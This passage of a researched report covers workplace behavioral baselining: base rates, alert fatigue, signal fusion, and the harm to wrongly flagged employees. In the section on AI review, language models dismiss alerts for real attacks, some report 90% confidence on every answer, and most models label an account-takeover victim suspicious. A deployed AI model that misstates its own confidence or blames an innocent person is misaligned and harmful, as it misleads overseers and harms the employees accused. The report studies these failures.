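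| 0.1% | 90% | 10 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 1 | 47% |

Half the alerts are right when the two terms in the denominator are equal, so f = πd / (1 − π), which is about 1 in 10,000 here. As a rule of thumb, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate.

Judging an alert by the error rates alone is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson analyzed it for intrusion detection in 2000, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still describes it as a main cause of alert fatigue, the tendency of overloaded analysts to miss real attacks. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it does not reveal the problem. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defense that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of honest interactions. If 1% of all interactions are attacks, 47.6% of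 the interruptions are justified. If 0.1% are attacks, only about 8% are justified, although the AUC is the same.

Real security teams face a similar imbalance. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one security operations center, the team that reviews an organization's alerts. The center received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of them corresponded to true attacks. Another 49% correctly detected the activity they were designed to detect, but that activity had a legitimate business reason. These were security alerts of every kind, but behavioral baselining software can also correctly detect a change in an employee's behavior that has a legitimate explanation.

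The worked example assumes that each employee gets a single check, that the checks are independent, and that everybody has the same fixed threshold. If the software instead checked 50 sentences per person and could raise a separate alert for each one, it would raise about 16,650 false alarms a day, though it would also have 50 chances to catch the impostor. The example also assumes that an impostor is active every day and is no harder to detect than the strangers in the challenge, who were not trying to imitate anyone. If the impostor were active on only 10 of 250 working days, precision over the year would be about 0.01%.

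### What the error rate means for one employee

For an employee, the chance of a false alarm over a year matters more than the chance on a single day. With a daily false alarm rate f, the chance of at least one false alarm in 250 working days is 1 − (1 − f)^250.

| Daily false alarm rate | Average false alarms per person a year | Chance of at least one | Employees affected, out of 10,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
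| 1% | 2.5 | 92% | 9,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 22% | 2,200 |
| 0.01% | 0.025 | 2.5% | 250 |

At 3.33%, the average employee would set off about eight false alarms a year.

These figures assume that everyone has the same false alarm rate and that each day is independent of the last. In practice, false alarms cluster on certain people, as they did in the Unix experiment and in the test of IdentityMailer.

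When false alarms cluster, they affect fewer employees, but each of those employees is flagged more often. Suppose 100 employees have a daily false alarm rate of 10% and the other 9,900 have a rate of zero. The average is still 0.1%, and the company still gets ten false alarms a day. If everyone had the same rate, 22% of the workforce would be affected during the year. Here, 1% of the workforce sets off all the false alarms, about 25 each.

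It also means that, in this example, an alert about one of the 100 is less likely to be right than the average alert across the company, while an alert about anyone else is always right. An analyst who does not know this might treat the person with the most alerts as the most suspicious.

### Choosing a threshold that analysts can handle

A security team can set the threshold according to how many alerts its analysts have time to review. Ghantasala and colleagues set it at the 1 − k/N quantile of recent scores, where k is the number of alerts analysts can review in a day and N is the number of people or events the system scores. A share k/N of recent activity scored above this threshold. With 10,000 employees and time for ten reviews, the threshold is the 99.9th percentile.

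This method controls the workload but not the precision. If the company has one impostor and reviews ten people a day, at least nine of the ten alerts are false, so precision cannot exceed 10% even if the system ranks the impostor first every day.

The method does not control the workload exactly either, because it sets the threshold from past scores, and behavior changes over time. In the test on Los Alamos sign-ins, the target was ten alerts a day, but different versions of the detector averaged between 5.9 and 16.3. Ghantasala and colleagues recommend recalculating the threshold regularly. They also suggest a second, higher threshold for automatic responses, and would allow only responses that do not restrict anyone's access.

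Another approach is to check fewer actions. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the activity. Suppose the company with 10,000 employees checks only the 200 people who change payment details that day, and the impostor is one of them. With the error rates from the typing challenge, it would get about seven false alarms and a precision of about 13%, compared with 0.3% when it checks everybody. The detector is no better than before, so the higher precision comes entirely from the higher base rate. However, an impostor who reads confidential files but never changes payment details would go unchecked.

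### Combining several signals

Bayes' rule has a second form that shows what each additional signal contributes:

odds after the alert = odds before × d / f

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so one impostor among 10,000 people means odds of 1 to 9,999. When a signal flags someone, the odds that the person is an impostor are multiplied by d / f, which is about 29 for the typing system. A second signal multiplies the odds again by its own ratio if it is independent of the first. The table assumes that every signal has the error rates from the typing challenge and that the system raises an alert only when all of them flag the same person.

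| Signals required | Impostors caught | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 97% | 333 | 0.3% |
| Two, independent | 93% | 11 | 7.8% |
| Three, independent | 90% | 0.4 | 71% |
| Two, if the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 93% | 166 | 0.6% |

Three mediocre signals would therefore make most alerts correct if they were independent, but signals about the same person seldom are. An employee who travels with a replacement laptop signs in from an unfamiliar device, in an unfamiliar place and perhaps at an unusual hour, and the new keyboard changes their typing rhythm, so one innocent cause can produce four signals. In the last row of the table, the second signal appears in half of the cases where the first is a false alarm, so it only doubles the odds that the alert is correct, whereas an independent signal would multiply them by 29.

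*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared ways of combining signals in a simulation based on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The simulated company had 200 people, 343 devices and 35 kinds of log, and it faced 26 types of attack, including stolen sessions, dishonest insiders and compromised software. Canale measured how many attacks each method caught before it reached ten false alarms a day.

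Behavioral baselines whose alerts went straight to analysts caught 7%. Adding up the scores of several detectors caught only 2%. A formula called noisy-OR caught 10%. It updates a person's or device's risk r with each new signal of weight w:

new risk = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each give a risk of 0.75, and a third of the same weight raises it to 0.875. The formula counts each signal as separate evidence, so it overstates the risk when several signals have the same cause.

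The share rose to 49% when Canale gave less weight to signals that appear often. The weight is w = s / (1 + n/10), where s is the signal's score and n is the number of times its rule triggers per day. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule triggers once a day and 0.08 if it triggers 90 times. This removes much of the everyday noise but does not solve the problem of correlation, since a single unusual trip can still trigger several rare signals at once.

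Canale also tried spreading risk between connected people, devices and services. When the system received a signal about one of them, it added 40% of the signal's weight to the others that appeared in the same events. The system then caught 81% of attacks that crossed several systems, up from 62%, but total false alarms rose from 11 to 19 a day when each version used its normal threshold. A drawback is that an employee's risk can go up because of something that happened on a shared device or service.

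These results are best cases because the simulation logged every system, linked every device to its owner, and contained about 35 attacks a day among 200 people, far more than a real company would have. Canale had also tuned the detection rules when only 16 of the 26 attack types existed. The best combined method caught 97% of attacks of those 16 types, but only 30% of attacks of the ten types added later.

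The methods almost completely failed on real sign-in records from Los Alamos. The records produced 32,000 signals a day for first-time combinations of user and computer. Only one alert pointed to the security testers' activity, even with up to 100 false alarms allowed per day. The data consisted of a single log, so the software had few other signals to combine.

### Adding up risk over time

Weak signals can also accumulate over time. Slightly unusual typing on one day deserves little attention, but the same deviation on three days might. If the days were independent, precision would rise from 0.3% to 71%, just as it would with three independent signals. However, an employee with a wrist injury would also fail the check three days in a row. Repetition helps rule out random errors but does not distinguish an impostor from an employee whose typing has undergone a lasting, innocent change.

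A system that accumulates risk also has to let it fade. Canale used a half-life, the time in which a risk score falls by half if no new signal arrives. A one-hour half-life leaves only 0.4% of the original score after an eight-hour working day. A 24-hour half-life leaves 79%, and unrelated oddities from one day are added to those from the next. When Canale lengthened the half-life from 1 hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day. Canale therefore recommends that risk fade quickly, but this makes it harder to connect the steps of an attack that takes weeks.

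Google's Facade adds up risk over a whole week, but its grouping of similar actions keeps some of this noise out of the total.

### Ranking alerts instead of using a cutoff

Analysts can sort alerts by risk and work down the list until they run out of time, instead of using a fixed threshold. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on eight collections of security alerts. It ranked each alert by five properties: its official severity, how many alerts occurred on the same computer around the same time, how many types those alerts included, how rare the alert's type was, and how irregularly that type occurred.

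Combining all five properties gave an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. Uetz and colleagues chose the weights for each collection using only the other seven, so the result reasonably tests how the method works on new data. The most useful single property was the number of different alert types, with an AUC of 0.87. A false alarm is often one rule triggering repeatedly, while an attack with several steps tends to trigger different rules.

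In one collection, 44 of 9,186 alerts were true. The combined ranking put 43 of those 44 in the top 10%, while a ranking by severity would have put about 29 there. Analysts using the combined ranking could read about 919 alerts instead of all 9,186, but roughly 95% of the alerts they read would still be false.

Rarity by itself did no better than chance, which seems to contradict Canale's results. One reason is that in some of the collections the attack produced a large share of all alerts, up to 98%, so its alerts were the common ones. Uetz and colleagues also measured how rare a type of alert was over a day at most, whereas a personal baseline compares behavior with weeks of an employee's own history. Their result therefore does not show that personal baselines fail.

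There are other reasons not to apply these figures directly to employees. Only one of the eight collections contained real everyday activity, from 44 application servers at a company, and the attack on them was simulated. The researchers grouped alerts by computer or network address because most of the data did not include usernames, so they did not test a ranking of people. The best results also used alerts from both before and after the one being ranked, which means waiting about half an hour. That delay may be acceptable for an investigation but is too long for stopping a payment. With only earlier alerts, the average AUC fell to 0.75.

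Ranking also becomes harder as a company grows. In Canale's simulation, one of the better combined methods caught 62% of attacks with at most ten false alarms a day. When Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten but kept the same limit, it caught 32%, because ten times as much ordinary activity could rank above each attack.

### Human and AI review of alerts

An alert normally goes to a reviewer, who can dismiss it before anyone contacts the employee. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), experienced analysts recognize about 85–90% of real attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. At these rates, the 333 daily false alarms in the worked example would fall to between 67 and 100, and precision would rise from 0.3% to about 1%, so about 99% of the alerts that passed review would still be false.

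Language models can review far more alerts than people can. In Canale's simulation, a model received each combined alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and information about the people and devices involved. The two Google models tested cut false alarms by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to about 3. But they also dismissed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had caught (31–44%). Counting only the alerts that a model closed correctly would hide these missed attacks.

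Limiting when the model could dismiss alerts worked better. Canale added fixed rules that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model dismiss others only when it gave a confidence of at least 90%. With Gemini 4 as the reviewer and a better detector in front of it, the system caught 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. The outcome of 25 attacks depended on the model's verdict, and it dismissed none of them. In three new simulated periods, it dismissed 4 out of 23. The confidence requirement also depends on the model estimating its own confidence accurately, and some smaller models that Canale had trained for the task gave 90% with every answer.

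#### Same score, different number of suspects

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models on 51 days of records from a simulated company. Each model first chose which employees to investigate and then gave a verdict on each. The main comparison involved two dishonest insiders.

DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B had the same F1 score of 0.80 for their verdicts. Both correctly identified the two insiders and wrongly accused one other person, which gives a precision of 2/3, a detection rate of 1 and an F1 of 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.80. But DeepSeek had selected 3 people for investigation, while Llama had selected 41, of whom 39 had done nothing wrong. The F1 score did not reflect this difference because it counted only the final verdicts.

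The person wrongly accused, Chris, was the victim of an account takeover. One of the dishonest insiders phoned Chris, a colleague, and 17 minutes later someone signed in to Chris's account from a private internet address. All ten models connected the call with the sign-in, but eight classified Chris as suspicious or a likely threat.

Only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared Chris. Opus's response noted that the sign-in used a different kind of device and identity check from his usual ones, and that his normal work had continued that day. In this case, the personal baseline was evidence in the employee's favor. A system that attributes every anomaly to the account holder would ignore that evidence.

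The test covered one simulated company and one victim, so it does not show how often AI reviewers make this mistake. Newer models might do better than the ones Flynt used.

#### Microsoft's 80% precision

The largest published figures from real customers are much more encouraging. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an AI agent that investigates security incidents and writes a new alert when it finds malicious activity that existing alerts do not cover. Over 120 days, customers at 208 organizations graded 1,088 of its alerts and marked 871 as correct, a precision of 80.1%.

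This figure covers alerts about security threats in general, so it does not measure how well the system identifies impostors. Deviations from personal baselines are only one kind of evidence the agent uses. The agent also starts with incidents that other software has already rated important, so the base rate is far higher than among all employees. Precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for the stage in which attackers first gain access. Freitas and Gharib explain that this stage often provides little context and can look like a harmless unusual sign-in. Account takeover is hard to detect for the same reason.

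The customers chose which alerts to grade, and they may have been more likely to grade those that were obviously right or wrong. The ten organizations that gave the most grades supplied 23% of the total, so no small group dominated the result. But the 208 organizations that graded alerts are a small fraction of the tens of thousands that use the system.

Precision also does not measure missed attacks. In a separate test, Microsoft's researchers hid some of the alerts from ten complex incidents. The agent, running a newer model than the one customers had graded, found about two thirds of the missing activity. Other alerts from those incidents were still visible, so the test does not show how many attacks the agent would miss if nothing else had drawn attention to them.

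### How analysts respond to frequent false alarms

When there are too many alerts, some go unanswered, and correct ones can be among them. Freitas and Gharib report that organizations can see up to 232 incidents a day and that 51% are never resolved.

The effect of false alarms on the judgment of analysts who do read the alerts is less clear. *Cry Wolf* (2020) cites research in which people monitoring a system performed worse when real events were rare and false alarms common. In the paper's own experiment, 51 participants each judged 50 alerts about "impossible travel", where one account signs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time available. Half of the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

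Participants accepted some false alarms as real. Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, link this to the security industry's practice of prioritizing catching attacks, even if that means more false alarms. They also suggest that analysts can become comfortable with frequent false alarms because these teach them what normal activity looks like. This suggestion is partly based on personal experience and may not hold at lower precision. Even in the harder version of the experiment, one alert in seven was real, compared with about one in 345 that would be real at the company in the worked example.

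Analysts can also change the rules to prevent a false alarm from recurring. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a shared collection of rules for detecting attacks. Its maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the collection's only one for a particular type of attack, so the maintainers do not seem to have reviewed the riskiest exceptions first.

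Each exception may be sensible when someone adds it. Removing it later is harder because someone has to find out why it was added and whether the reason still applies, and usually nobody has that job.

Exceptions for individual employees could have a similar effect, although SigmaHQ's rules are not personal baselines and the study did not examine such exceptions. If an engineer often works at night, telling the system to ignore her night-time sign-ins would prevent repeated false alarms. But it would also weaken protection against an intruder using her account at night, even after she moved to a daytime job. If each exception had an expiry date, someone would at least have to reconsider it.

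## What happens to an employee who is flagged

An employer's response to an alert can range from asking the employee to enter a code sent to their phone to firing the employee. The steps and their order vary between employers. The table lists common responses by severity, with the likely effect of each on an office employee who has done nothing wrong.

| Response | What a false alarm costs the employee | How easily the employer can reverse it |
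|---|---|---|
| Step-up check | Seconds or minutes, if they can pass it | At once |
| Call from security | An interruption and some embarrassment | Easily, if the team closes the alert |
| Blocked session | Lost working time, or lost pay for people paid by the job | Quickly, if someone with authority is available |
| Covert review of messages and files | Privacy, often without their knowledge | Hardly, because reviewers cannot unread what they read |
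| Referral to human resources | Stress, and a record that may affect later decisions | Partly, by correcting the record |
| Suspension | Contact with colleagues, reputation and sometimes pay | Slowly, and rarely without gossip |
| Dismissal | Income, benefits and career | Often only through litigation, and seldom in full |

### Checks, calls and blocked accounts

A step-up check is the gentlest response because the employee can resolve a false alarm without anyone accusing them. But the check itself can be wrong. In 2021 Uber Eats removed a courier, Pa Edrissa Manjang, from its platform because its face recognition system found "continued mismatches" in his selfies. Eastern Eye's *Uber Eats driver gets payout over racially-biased face scans* reports that the app had repeatedly prompted him for new photos, although he said his appearance had not changed. According to Bates Wells, the law firm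 that represented him, he settled his discrimination claim after two and a half years, when it was still at a preliminary stage. Uber Eats later reinstated him.

Manjang's case involved no behavioral baseline, and the settlement did not resolve whether the system discriminated. But employees could end up in a similar position if their employer uses face scans as the extra identity check after a flag. The baselining system could flag someone by mistake, and the face scan could then fail to recognize them.

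A call from security can resolve alerts that a verification code cannot, because the employee can explain that they are traveling or have a new keyboard. The caller should use a phone number the company already had on file, since an intruder who controls the account could answer an email or chat message.

Blocking an account stops an intruder immediately, but if the user is a genuine employee, it stops them from working. A salaried employee may lose only a morning's work, while someone paid by the job loses income. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automated decisions about its drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by CNIL, the French authority that cooperated on the case, says Uber had temporarily deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud with no human involvement.

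Uber automatically suspended drivers whom its systems flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise fares, Euronext reported. Uber said that these suspensions were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It plans to appeal the fine, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*. The drivers were platform workers, not employees suspected of being impostors, but an automatic block has the same immediate effect on both.

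An accused worker may also lose work with other companies. ITV's *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) quotes Abdifatah Abdalla, who said he lost his work with two other ride-hailing companies as well as Uber. The court ordered Uber to reinstate him and five others, but this was a default judgment because Uber failed to appear.

### How an impersonation alert becomes suspicion of the employee

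An anomaly score shows only that activity was unusual for an account. Investigators need other evidence to show that someone else was using the account, and different evidence to show that the employee did something wrong. If an intruder was responsible, the employee is normally a victim.

An employee can come under suspicion even after proving their identity. Suppose a finance analyst downloads 200 files late at night, and the software raises an alert for a possible account takeover. The security team calls, and the analyst confirms making the downloads. That rules out an impostor, but the analyst is now on record as admitting to a bulk download at night, which may look like data theft. Because account takeover and data theft by an employee share the label "insider threat", this shift in suspicion is easy to miss.

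Passing the identity check is not evidence of dishonesty. Suppose 1,000 alerts include three that concern impostors, two that concern dishonest employees and 995 that concern people who did nothing wrong. If the check identifies all three impostors, 997 alerts remain, and the share that concern dishonest employees rises only from 0.200% to 0.201%. An employer that wants to investigate the analyst for theft needs another reason, such as evidence that the files had no connection with the analyst's work.

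AI reviewers can also blame the victim of an account takeover, as eight of ten models did in Flynt's simulation. Some of them found the evidence that cleared the victim, Chris. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that all his other sign-ins that day came from his known device and the company's network, and DeepSeek v3.2 identified him as a victim of social engineering, the manipulation of people to gain access. Both models still called him suspicious. Mistral Large and GLM-5 treated him as an attacker.

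The models could choose only "innocent", "suspicious" or "likely threat", with no option for a victim whose account was compromised. Two models still chose "innocent", so the missing option did not force the error. Adding it might help reviewers distinguish accounts that need protection from people who need investigating.

Human managers can make a similar mistake. The retailer Marks and Spencer dismissed Mark Brennan, who had worked there for over a decade, after his staff discount card was used 73 times in six weeks. His wife had secretly copied and shared it. Walsh's *Ex-M&S employee awarded €2,000 for unfair dismissal* (2026) reports that the uses were often simultaneous and that only one was directly linked to Brennan. The Irish Times' *Firing of M&S worker after wife secretly copied staff discount card* (2026) reports that an adjudicator at Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission ruled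 that the company was wrong to use the "nuclear option" of dismissal. The simultaneous purchases pointed to several users, as the conflicting devices did on Chris's account, although the case did not involve behavioral baselining.

### Covert reviews and referrals

Security staff may read an employee's messages and files before telling the employee about an alert. This can make sense if an intruder might be watching the account or a dishonest employee might destroy evidence. But it also means that strangers may read an innocent employee's private messages, medical details or complaints about a manager.

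The US Commerce Department's former Investigations and Threat Management Service (ITMS) is a well-documented example of poorly controlled reviews. In 2014 the department made this small unit the "hub" of its insider threat program, with responsibility for analyzing warning signs about staff. People led the investigations, which included keyword searches, so the case shows what can happen after an employee comes under suspicion, but not how accurate baselines are.

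The US Department of Commerce's *Report of the Programmatic Review of the Investigations and Threat Management Service* (2021) found no clear standard for when the service (ITMS) could obtain an employee's email. The department's lawyers and a federal agent interviewed 47 people for the review. They could not count the email searches because investigators sometimes made requests by phone or in person. In one case, someone alleged that ITMS had obtained emails to see what an employee had told the department's inspector general, who investigates misconduct. The inspector general could not establish why ITMS had requested them.

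ITMS also had several of the department's bureaus search their servers for Mandarin phrases. The search terms included the names of Chinese programs that recruit foreign scientists, which ITMS was investigating, and ordinary words such as "thousand". Such searches would presumably flag more innocent messages from employees who write in Mandarin than from other employees.

Official accounts disagree about the role of ethnicity. The department's reviewers found no clear evidence that bias motivated any particular investigation, and no evidence for an allegation that ITMS had searched for ethnic surnames. They acknowledged, however, that ITMS's poor records and weak oversight made it hard to reassure employees. A Senate Commerce Committee report concluded that ITMS had conducted "race-based" investigations, according to Axios' *Commerce unit went "rogue" with race-based investigations, Senate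 report says*. The committee began its inquiry after whistleblowers came forward, as its *Wicker Releases Committee Report Revealing Abuse at the Commerce Department* explains.

ITMS had about 1,945 open cases when the review began, but only 54 had reached a full investigation. The reviewers estimated that 85% to 90% of the open cases had been inactive since before January 2020. Hundreds of the open cases concerned people who had written to the Secretary of Commerce, so the total does not show how many employees were under suspicion.

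A manager who learns that a colleague has an open security case may assume there is evidence behind it. To reduce this risk, the reviewers recommended a notice in every ITMS file telling readers not to take action against anyone based on the unit's information without a legal review and independent verification.

When security refers an employee to human resources, a summary such as "abnormal access, high risk" omits how often such alerts are false and what else could explain the activity. Some agencies that the Commerce reviewers consulted keep the team that analyzes warning signs separate from criminal investigators. The analysis team can also refer people to a supervisor or an employee assistance program, which may be a better response when illness or trouble at home has changed someone's behavior.

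### Suspension and dismissal

A suspension can continue long after an investigation has stopped making progress. The Commerce Department's Investigations and Threat Management Service (ITMS) spent four years investigating the department's Office of Executive Support. The department's reviewers thought there were good reasons to start the investigation but found none for its length. Many of the office's employees were in a position much like suspension, paid to do nothing for a long time without being put on formal leave or given other work.

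An employee who successfully challenges a dismissal may still not get their job back. Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, lost her job after a human-led investigation. In April 2018 a federal administrative judge ruled the dismissal unlawful, called her the victim of a "gross injustice" and ordered her reinstatement with back pay, according to the state-run China Daily. She was still on indefinite leave when she settled a lawsuit she had filed in 2019. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, reported that she would receive $550,000 from the Commerce Department and an annuity valued at $1.25 million over ten years.

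#### A correct anomaly and a wrong accusation

A 2007 Massachusetts case closely resembles a false accusation based on an AI's peer-group comparison, although people made the comparison in this case. The state's Department of Industrial Accidents noticed that investigator Michael Fiola's work laptop used four times as much data as his colleagues' laptops. It examined the laptop, found child sexual abuse images and fired him. Prosecutors charged him that August, according to SC Media.

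Fiola's defense hired a forensic expert, who found that malicious software had downloaded the images without his knowledge. The laptop's antivirus protection was not working. Prosecutors dropped the case in June 2008, after a new state investigation found insufficient evidence that Fiola had downloaded the files. The data use was unusual and the images were real, but the employer had wrongly assumed that Fiola was responsible for them.

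In an interview in ABC News' *A Misconfigured Laptop, a Wrecked Life* (2008), Fiola said his managers handed him a dismissal letter, refused to discuss it and escorted him to his car. He lost his pay and insurance, and almost all his friends abandoned him. The authorities re-examined the evidence only after he hired the expert. His former employer stood by its decision after the charges were dropped, according to Tom's Hardware's *Man Cleared Of Child Porn Charges*.

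#### Dismissals based on activity logs

Australian tribunals have accepted computer logs as evidence for a dismissal in two cases, both of which came from productivity monitoring. In *Kumar v Hansen* (2026), a database manager was often late for online meetings, so his manager checked his activity. The employer used records from Microsoft Entra, which manages sign-ins, and from the security products Zscaler and SentinelOne. The records showed negligible activity on days when he had claimed full hours, including one when he had reportedly logged in for only ten minutes.

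According to Employment Law Worldview, he largely admitted the conduct, then challenged his dismissal and lost. He explained the gap in the logs by claiming that he had been reading a long report on paper, but the evidence showed that the report was much shorter than he had said.

The earlier case, *Cheikho v Insurance Australia Group* (2023), relied partly on keystroke records. iTnews' *IAG used keystroke logging to investigate productivity of remote worker* reports that the employee's laptop recorded no keystrokes in up to 85% of her working hours in one month. The company also found she had not worked her full hours on 44 of 49 days. Hunt & Hunt's *FWC confirm Employers right to monitor employees WFH* (2023) explains that the tribunal upheld her dismissal.

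These rulings are a poor guide to whether a tribunal would accept an anomaly score. A score shows only how unusual the activity was, while a log can directly contradict an employee's claim to have worked a full day. But *Kumar* does show that an employer can dismiss someone using records from the security products that protect that person's account.

#### Why baseline cases seldom become public

None of these dismissals began with an alert from a personal behavioral baseline. There appears to be no publicly documented case of one that did, although some may exist in records that are hard to search.

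Dismissals that begin with an alert would rarely become public, for several reasons. The alert usually only starts an investigation, and the employer will probably cite the investigators' findings in the dismissal letter. The employee may never learn that software was involved, and the employer has a security reason not to reveal how it detects intruders. Many private employers in the United States can also dismiss people without giving a reason.

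Disputes that reach a tribunal may be settled, as Manjang's was, before anyone rules on the technology. Public bodies can face legal limits on what they disclose. The Commerce Department's reviewers could not say what action the department had taken against individual ITMS staff. The unit had made some of its supervisors and lawyers sign non-disclosure agreements, which discouraged them from discussing its work even with each other.

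### Who is likely to be flagged more often

Researchers have measured some differences between groups, but many others are only plausible. Keystroke tests found small gaps in accuracy by age and gender, and the test of IdentityMailer suggested more false alarms for people who often write email at night. The groups in the next table have been studied less.

| Group | Possible cause of extra false alarms | Evidence |
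|---|---|---|
| People with injuries or disabilities | Typing changes with pain, tremor, fatigue or assistive technology | Plausible, with some support from research on fatigue and one-handed typing |
| Shift workers | Sign-in times change with the schedule | Plausible, and follows from how some systems score the hour |
| Carers with irregular hours | Work is spread over many hours of the day | Plausible, for the same reason |
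| Second-language writers | Style changes when they use translation or editing software | Plausible, with indirect support from research on AI editing |
| People in rare roles | Few or no colleagues do similar work | Plausible, and depends on the design |

Irregular hours could raise an employee's score under the formula that Ghantasala and colleagues use for sign-in times. The employee in the earlier example scored 1.0 for signing in at the usual hour. A carer with the same number of past sign-ins (200), spread evenly over 20 hours of the day, would score 3.0 for every routine sign-in. An employee moved from the day shift to the night shift could score 5.4 on the first night and still 3.1 after ten nights.

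Whether these scores cause false alarms depends on the threshold and the other signals the system uses. With a single threshold of 2.5 for everyone, the carer would trigger an alert at every sign-in. A higher threshold for the carer would solve that, but would also make it easier for an intruder to sign in at night undetected.

For people in rare roles, the risk of being wrongly flagged depends on how the system uses colleagues' behavior. Google's Facade does not penalize a rare job in itself, but a company's only export law specialist may have no similar colleagues whose activity would lead the system to dismiss a false alarm.

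No published study seems to compare false alarm rates for disabled and non-disabled employees. However, a recent dispute about cameras shows how a uniform monitoring rule can affect disabled workers. A British tribunal ruled that Holiday Extras discriminated against a remote worker who has autism, ADHD and anxiety by not letting her switch off her camera (Constantin, 2026, *Remote worker with anxiety wins discrimination case*).

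A remote worker in New Jersey alleges that Sutherland Healthcare Solutions fired her for refusing to let AI software photograph her through her webcam about 160 times a day. Her doctor had cited anxiety and lupus flare-ups, according to Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026). Her case does not concern a behavioral baseline, and a court has yet to judge her allegations. With baselining, an employee who repeatedly fails a typing check because of a tremor might have to choose between disclosing the condition and remaining under suspicion.

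### Whether reviewers correct the system

Employers often present human review as protection against mistakes. In the dispute with Manjang, Uber said its identity check included "robust human review", according to the BBC's *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. However, reviewers may accept a computer's suggestion too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Dutch courts disagreed about whether human review was meaningful in a separate dispute over drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud. Uber said that specialists investigated each warning from its software and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated an account. A lower court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in 2023, saying the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act",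 in a translation by the London barristers Fountain Court Chambers.

Uber had not spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court also could not identify any case in which reviewers had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to make a final decision. A second reviewer gives limited protection if both reviewers see the same warning and data and neither hears the driver's explanation.

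The experiments in *SIR-Bench* and *Cry Wolf* tested how well people tell attacks from false alarms. They do not show how often a reviewer clears a wrongly suspected colleague after hearing the colleague's explanation, or whether a high risk score makes the reviewer less willing to believe it.

Managers may also defer to investigators. At the Commerce Department, employees were reluctant to question ITMS staff, who carried badges and claimed powers in criminal and intelligence matters. The department's reviewers believed this contributed to weak oversight.

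### What an employee needs to contest an alert

An employee cannot contest an alert without knowing about it, so reviewers eventually have to either close a covert review or tell the employee about it. An employee who is told needs enough detail to offer another explanation. For example, if they know that the system found unusually long key presses on Tuesday afternoon, they can point out that they had a bandaged finger, which they could not do if they knew only that their typing had an anomaly score of 12 and the threshold was 8.

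For a suspected account takeover, useful details include the time, device, network address and files involved. The employee should also be able to see the past activity the system used for comparison, because their own history may clear them, as Chris's usual devices did in the simulation.

Employers may worry that such details would help a real intruder or a hired impostor avoid detection. They can reduce this risk by disclosing the facts about the flagged events but not the thresholds or the full list of features. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions, according to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions.

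Investigators must also document evidence well enough for others to check it. The Commerce reviewers examined nine ITMS evidence forms and found that five had no case number. Forms for email searches did not name the person or account searched. Records like these make it hard for an employee or an independent reviewer to tell what investigators collected or why.

Access to records may not be enough for an employee who cannot interpret them. Fiola's case changed only after he paid for a forensic expert, which many employees could not afford. An employer could pay for an independent examination before dismissing someone on technical evidence.

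An employer can give an employee a fair hearing and still act against real misconduct. In *Kumar*, the employer described the allegations, met the employee and offered to let him bring a support person. The tribunal considered the process fair despite the brief investigation. Fiola says he had no chance to respond before he lost his job.

Scores from models that turn behavior into vectors are harder to challenge, because even the security team may not know which habit caused a high score. A new test may be more useful than an explanation of the original score. The employee could prove their identity in person and type new samples on the same keyboard. If these also fail to match the profile, the employee's typing has probably changed, and the alert is weak evidence that anyone else used the account. If the new samples match, the original anomaly could still have come from an intruder, a temporary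 injury or a software fault.

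## How being profiled changes what employees do

Profiling can change the behavior of employees who never set off an alert. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful behavior because they are being watched or think they are. Monitoring that deters an employee from stealing data works as intended, but it has a chilling effect if it also deters an employee from writing to a union representative, even if the employer never meant it to.

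Employees react to the monitoring they believe is happening. Someone who wrongly thinks that security staff read every message may stop writing candidly, while someone who has never heard of the monitoring software has no reason to change. Chilling effects are hard to measure because logs don't show the emails that people decided not to send. Researchers have to compare monitored people with similar unmonitored people, or ask employees what they do differently.

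### The pressure to stay the same

Behavioral baselining flags employees when they depart from their own habits. Employees usually don't know which habits the software measures or how large a change will trigger an alert, so the safest course is to keep doing what they did last month. Most workplace rules, by contrast, specify in advance what to avoid, so an employee barred from gambling websites is still free to visit any others.

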